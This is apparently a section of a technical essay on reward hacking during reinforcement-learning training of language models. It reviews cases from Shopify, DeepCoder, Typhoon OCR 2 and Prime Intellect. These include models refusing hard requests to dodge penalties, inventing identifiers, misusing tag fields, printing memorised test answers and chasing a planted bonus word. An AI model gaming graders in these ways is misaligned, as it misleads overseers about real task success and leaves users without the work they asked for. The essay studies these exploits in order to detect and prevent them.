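Running systems reveal grader errors that a planned experiment might miss. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, an engineering post based on a 2025 conference talk, describes Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. Shopify trained its model with GRPO and a gated reward that combined syntax and schema checks with grades from judging models.

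During training, the model found several ways to score well without doing the task. On difficult requests, it explained why it couldn't help instead of trying, which Shopify calls opt-out hacking. It invented identifiers and used values that a field did not allow. It also used customer tags, which can hold any text, in place of the proper fields. For example, when asked for customers whose status was enabled, it searched for the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status field.

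The tag error is close to a mistake in structured extraction, because the model found the right word but put it in the wrong field. A scorer that compared only the values, ignoring capitalization, would have given full marks, while one that compared field and value together would have given none. Shopify doesn't publish its scoring formula, so we can't tell whether such answers earned partial credit or the judge accepted them as right. The opt-outs would make sense if a refusal scored higher than a failed attempt, as "I don't know" does in the three-level reward of the TruthRL experiments, but Shopify doesn't give those scores either.

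In response, Shopify updated the syntax checks and judges to recognise these failures, which raised the accuracy of the checks from about 93 to 99 per cent and the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.66 to 0.75. It did not report changing the amount of partial credit. After the fixes, the quality of whole conversations was level with that of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the post shows a repaired training run but no gain in overall quality from reinforcement learning.

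A grader that is 93 per cent accurate on one set of outputs may be less accurate on another. If it wrongly accepts one rare kind of answer, training makes that answer more common, and the grader's error rate rises. A builder therefore needs to measure the grader's accuracy again on outputs from late in training.

### Why DeepCoder gave nothing for some tests

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCoder*, most clearly state the fear that partial credit causes such exploits. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. They tested each program on up to 15 of the problem's hardest tests, judged by input length. A program earned 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise.

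They avoided giving credit for the share of tests passed because it "may lead to reward hacking". A model could print the expected answers to known tests or settle for passing simple cases. With binary reward, the model improved from 53.0 to 60.6 per cent on a coding benchmark, but they report no run with partial credit. The result therefore shows only that binary reward can work for a model that already solves about half of the problems.

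They did observe hacking on problems with few tests, where models learned to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers. In response, they used only problems with at least five tests. This suggests that the number of tests matters as well as how a reward combines them, since an all-or-nothing reward is also easy to exploit when a problem has only two tests and the model has memorised both answers.

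Something like their second fear could plausibly occur with press releases. If most releases report no deaths, a model can write 0 every time and earn a fifth of the reward on most records without checking the text for casualties. Credit across fields would reward this habit even when the rest of the record was wrong. A builder could detect it by measuring accuracy only on releases that report deaths.

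### A training log with twelve tasks

Typhoon OCR 2 used partial credit much more freely. Its training covered 12 tasks, each with its own comparison. Nonesung and colleagues published a table of the larger model's average rewards over the first 100 and last 100 of its 500 training steps. Here are six of the rows.

| Task | Comparison with the reference | First 100 steps | Last 100 steps | Outputs scoring zero |
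|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-page layout | edit similarity of text (70%), box overlap (30%) | 0.747 | 0.766 | 3.5% |
| Questions about a document | ANLS | 0.713 | 0.869 | 18.8% |
| Tables | similarity of structure and cell text | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.1% |
| Formulas | edit similarity | 0.872 | 0.849 | 0.4% |
| Chart to JSON | F1, numbers within 5% | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.0% |
| Chart to table | F1, numbers within 5% | 0.670 | 0.698 | 22.6% |

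The reward for chart to JSON, the task most like structured extraction, fell by 0.071, but this is weak evidence of a problem. The model made 1,240 attempts at this task, eight for each prompt. If the prompts were spread evenly over training, each average covers only about 31 charts, and the two averages cover different charts. If the average reward per chart had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The reward for turning charts into tables, which uses nearly the same comparison, rose slightly. Nonesung and colleagues also caution that the small changes may reflect the choice of prompts.

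The 5 per cent tolerance is a more definite weakness. One of their example charts shows the Thai calendar years 2550 to 2560, which are all within 0.4 per cent of each other. If the scorer treats them as numbers, a model could get every year on the axis wrong and still receive full credit for them.

The penalties for structure cover eight kinds of fault, including boxes outside the page, invalid categories and code that doesn't parse, but they don't catch a false number in a well-formed record. For table tasks, a separate rule multiplies the score by 0.7 if the model writes the table in a format other than the one requested, so a perfect table in the wrong format still earns 70% of full marks.

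On a separate test of page transcription, 84 per cent of the overall reduction in text error came from about 14 of 317 pages, on which the model had previously repeated itself, stopped early or produced very inaccurate text. On the 285 pages that were acceptable both before and after, the average error fell only from 0.069 to 0.064. Edit similarity did no visible harm to ordinary transcription in this run, but did little to improve it. The average error isn't enough to tell whether the remaining mistakes included more wrong names. The finished model scored only 21.0 on a test of extracting key information, and Nonesung and colleagues did not measure the effect of any single part of the reward.

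### A loophole planted on purpose

In the Sidekick and Typhoon runs, nobody knew in advance which unintended behaviour to look for. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by contrast, describes experiments in which the researchers planted a loophole and waited for the model to find it. Prime Intellect sells training services, and the post promotes the company's hosted training with free credits and prizes for similar experiments.

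The model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had to write short texts that met explicit rules, such as using five sentences and no commas. The reward also included a bonus for the word "silver", which the instructions never mentioned. The researchers kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed how the scorer combined the explicit rules. The table shows how many training steps passed before half the outputs earned the bonus.

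| Score for the explicit rules | Course of that score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text meets every rule | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text meets any rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model exploited the bonus soonest when the task was scored all-or-nothing, which seems to contradict the concern of Luo and colleagues. GRPO's comparison of texts within a group can explain this. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.1 and all four texts in a group fail the strict test. If one contains "silver", it scores 0.1 and the others 0, so its advantage is +1.73. Now suppose the scorer instead gives credit for the share of rules each text meets, with a weight of 0.9. The "silver" text meets 60 per cent of them, and the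 others meet 80, 80 and 40 per cent. The combined scores are 0.64, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.36, and the advantage of the "silver" text falls to +0.20 because the other texts now earn credit for the real task.

The two concerns are compatible because they involve different loopholes. In the Prime Intellect experiment, the partial credit was for rules that the researchers wanted the model to follow, and the exploit earned a separate bonus. Luo and colleagues feared that the model would exploit the partial credit itself. An extraction reward could have either problem. For example, credit for each correct field might draw a model away from exploiting a flaw in the length term, but credit for similar names can't draw it away from writing similar names, because that is what the credit rewards.

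When the researchers added a rule banning the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model exploited the bonus more readily. They think the rule made the explicit task so hard that the bonus became the easiest way to gain reward. A builder who adds a strict check after every exploit could make the next exploit more attractive.

In another experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers gave a bonus for a different word in each run.

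| Bonus word | Share of outputs with the word before training | Steps until half the outputs had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare behaviour spreads slowly but is never safe. The direction of the result is convincing, but the starting rates of the rarest words are uncertain. All the percentages match counts out of 640 outputs, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. In extraction, a builder can't dismiss a kind of error just because the untrained model makes it once in several hundred records. Whether the error spreads depends on whether it gets a higher reward than the alternatives.

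These experiments were small and used a bonus that always rewarded the same word. Near-miss credit varies from document to document and is highest for the exact value, so a model may be slower to learn a general habit from it. The post doesn't report repeated runs of each setting, and it leaves tests of graded loopholes for future work.

### What the reports leave uncounted

None of these accounts gives a rate of reward hacking that a builder could apply to another system. Shopify names three kinds of exploit but doesn't say what share of outputs had them. Luo and colleagues don't count the memorised answers, and Prime Intellect created the behaviour it measured. Teams also have more reason to write about a striking exploit than about a training run without one. The rate may also depend heavily on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen 3 models were very slow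 to learn exploits in coding tasks unless the researchers asked for them, while GPT-OSS models carried exploits over to new problems much more readily.

The cause of these exploits is equally uncertain. Shopify changed its syntax checks and judges together, and Typhoon OCR 2 used one reward recipe throughout its main run. Without a second run that differs only in its partial credit, we cannot tell whether an exploit came from that credit, a faulty check or bad labels. Zhang and colleagues had such runs for Tool-N1 but inferred reward hacking from accuracy alone.

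A team already training an extractor could measure its own rate by checking a few hundred imperfect records, from early and late in training, against the documents. The sample doesn't have to be very large. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in 100 of their judge's decisions, so they could put its error rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Finding no mistakes in 300 decisions would lower that limit to 1 per cent.
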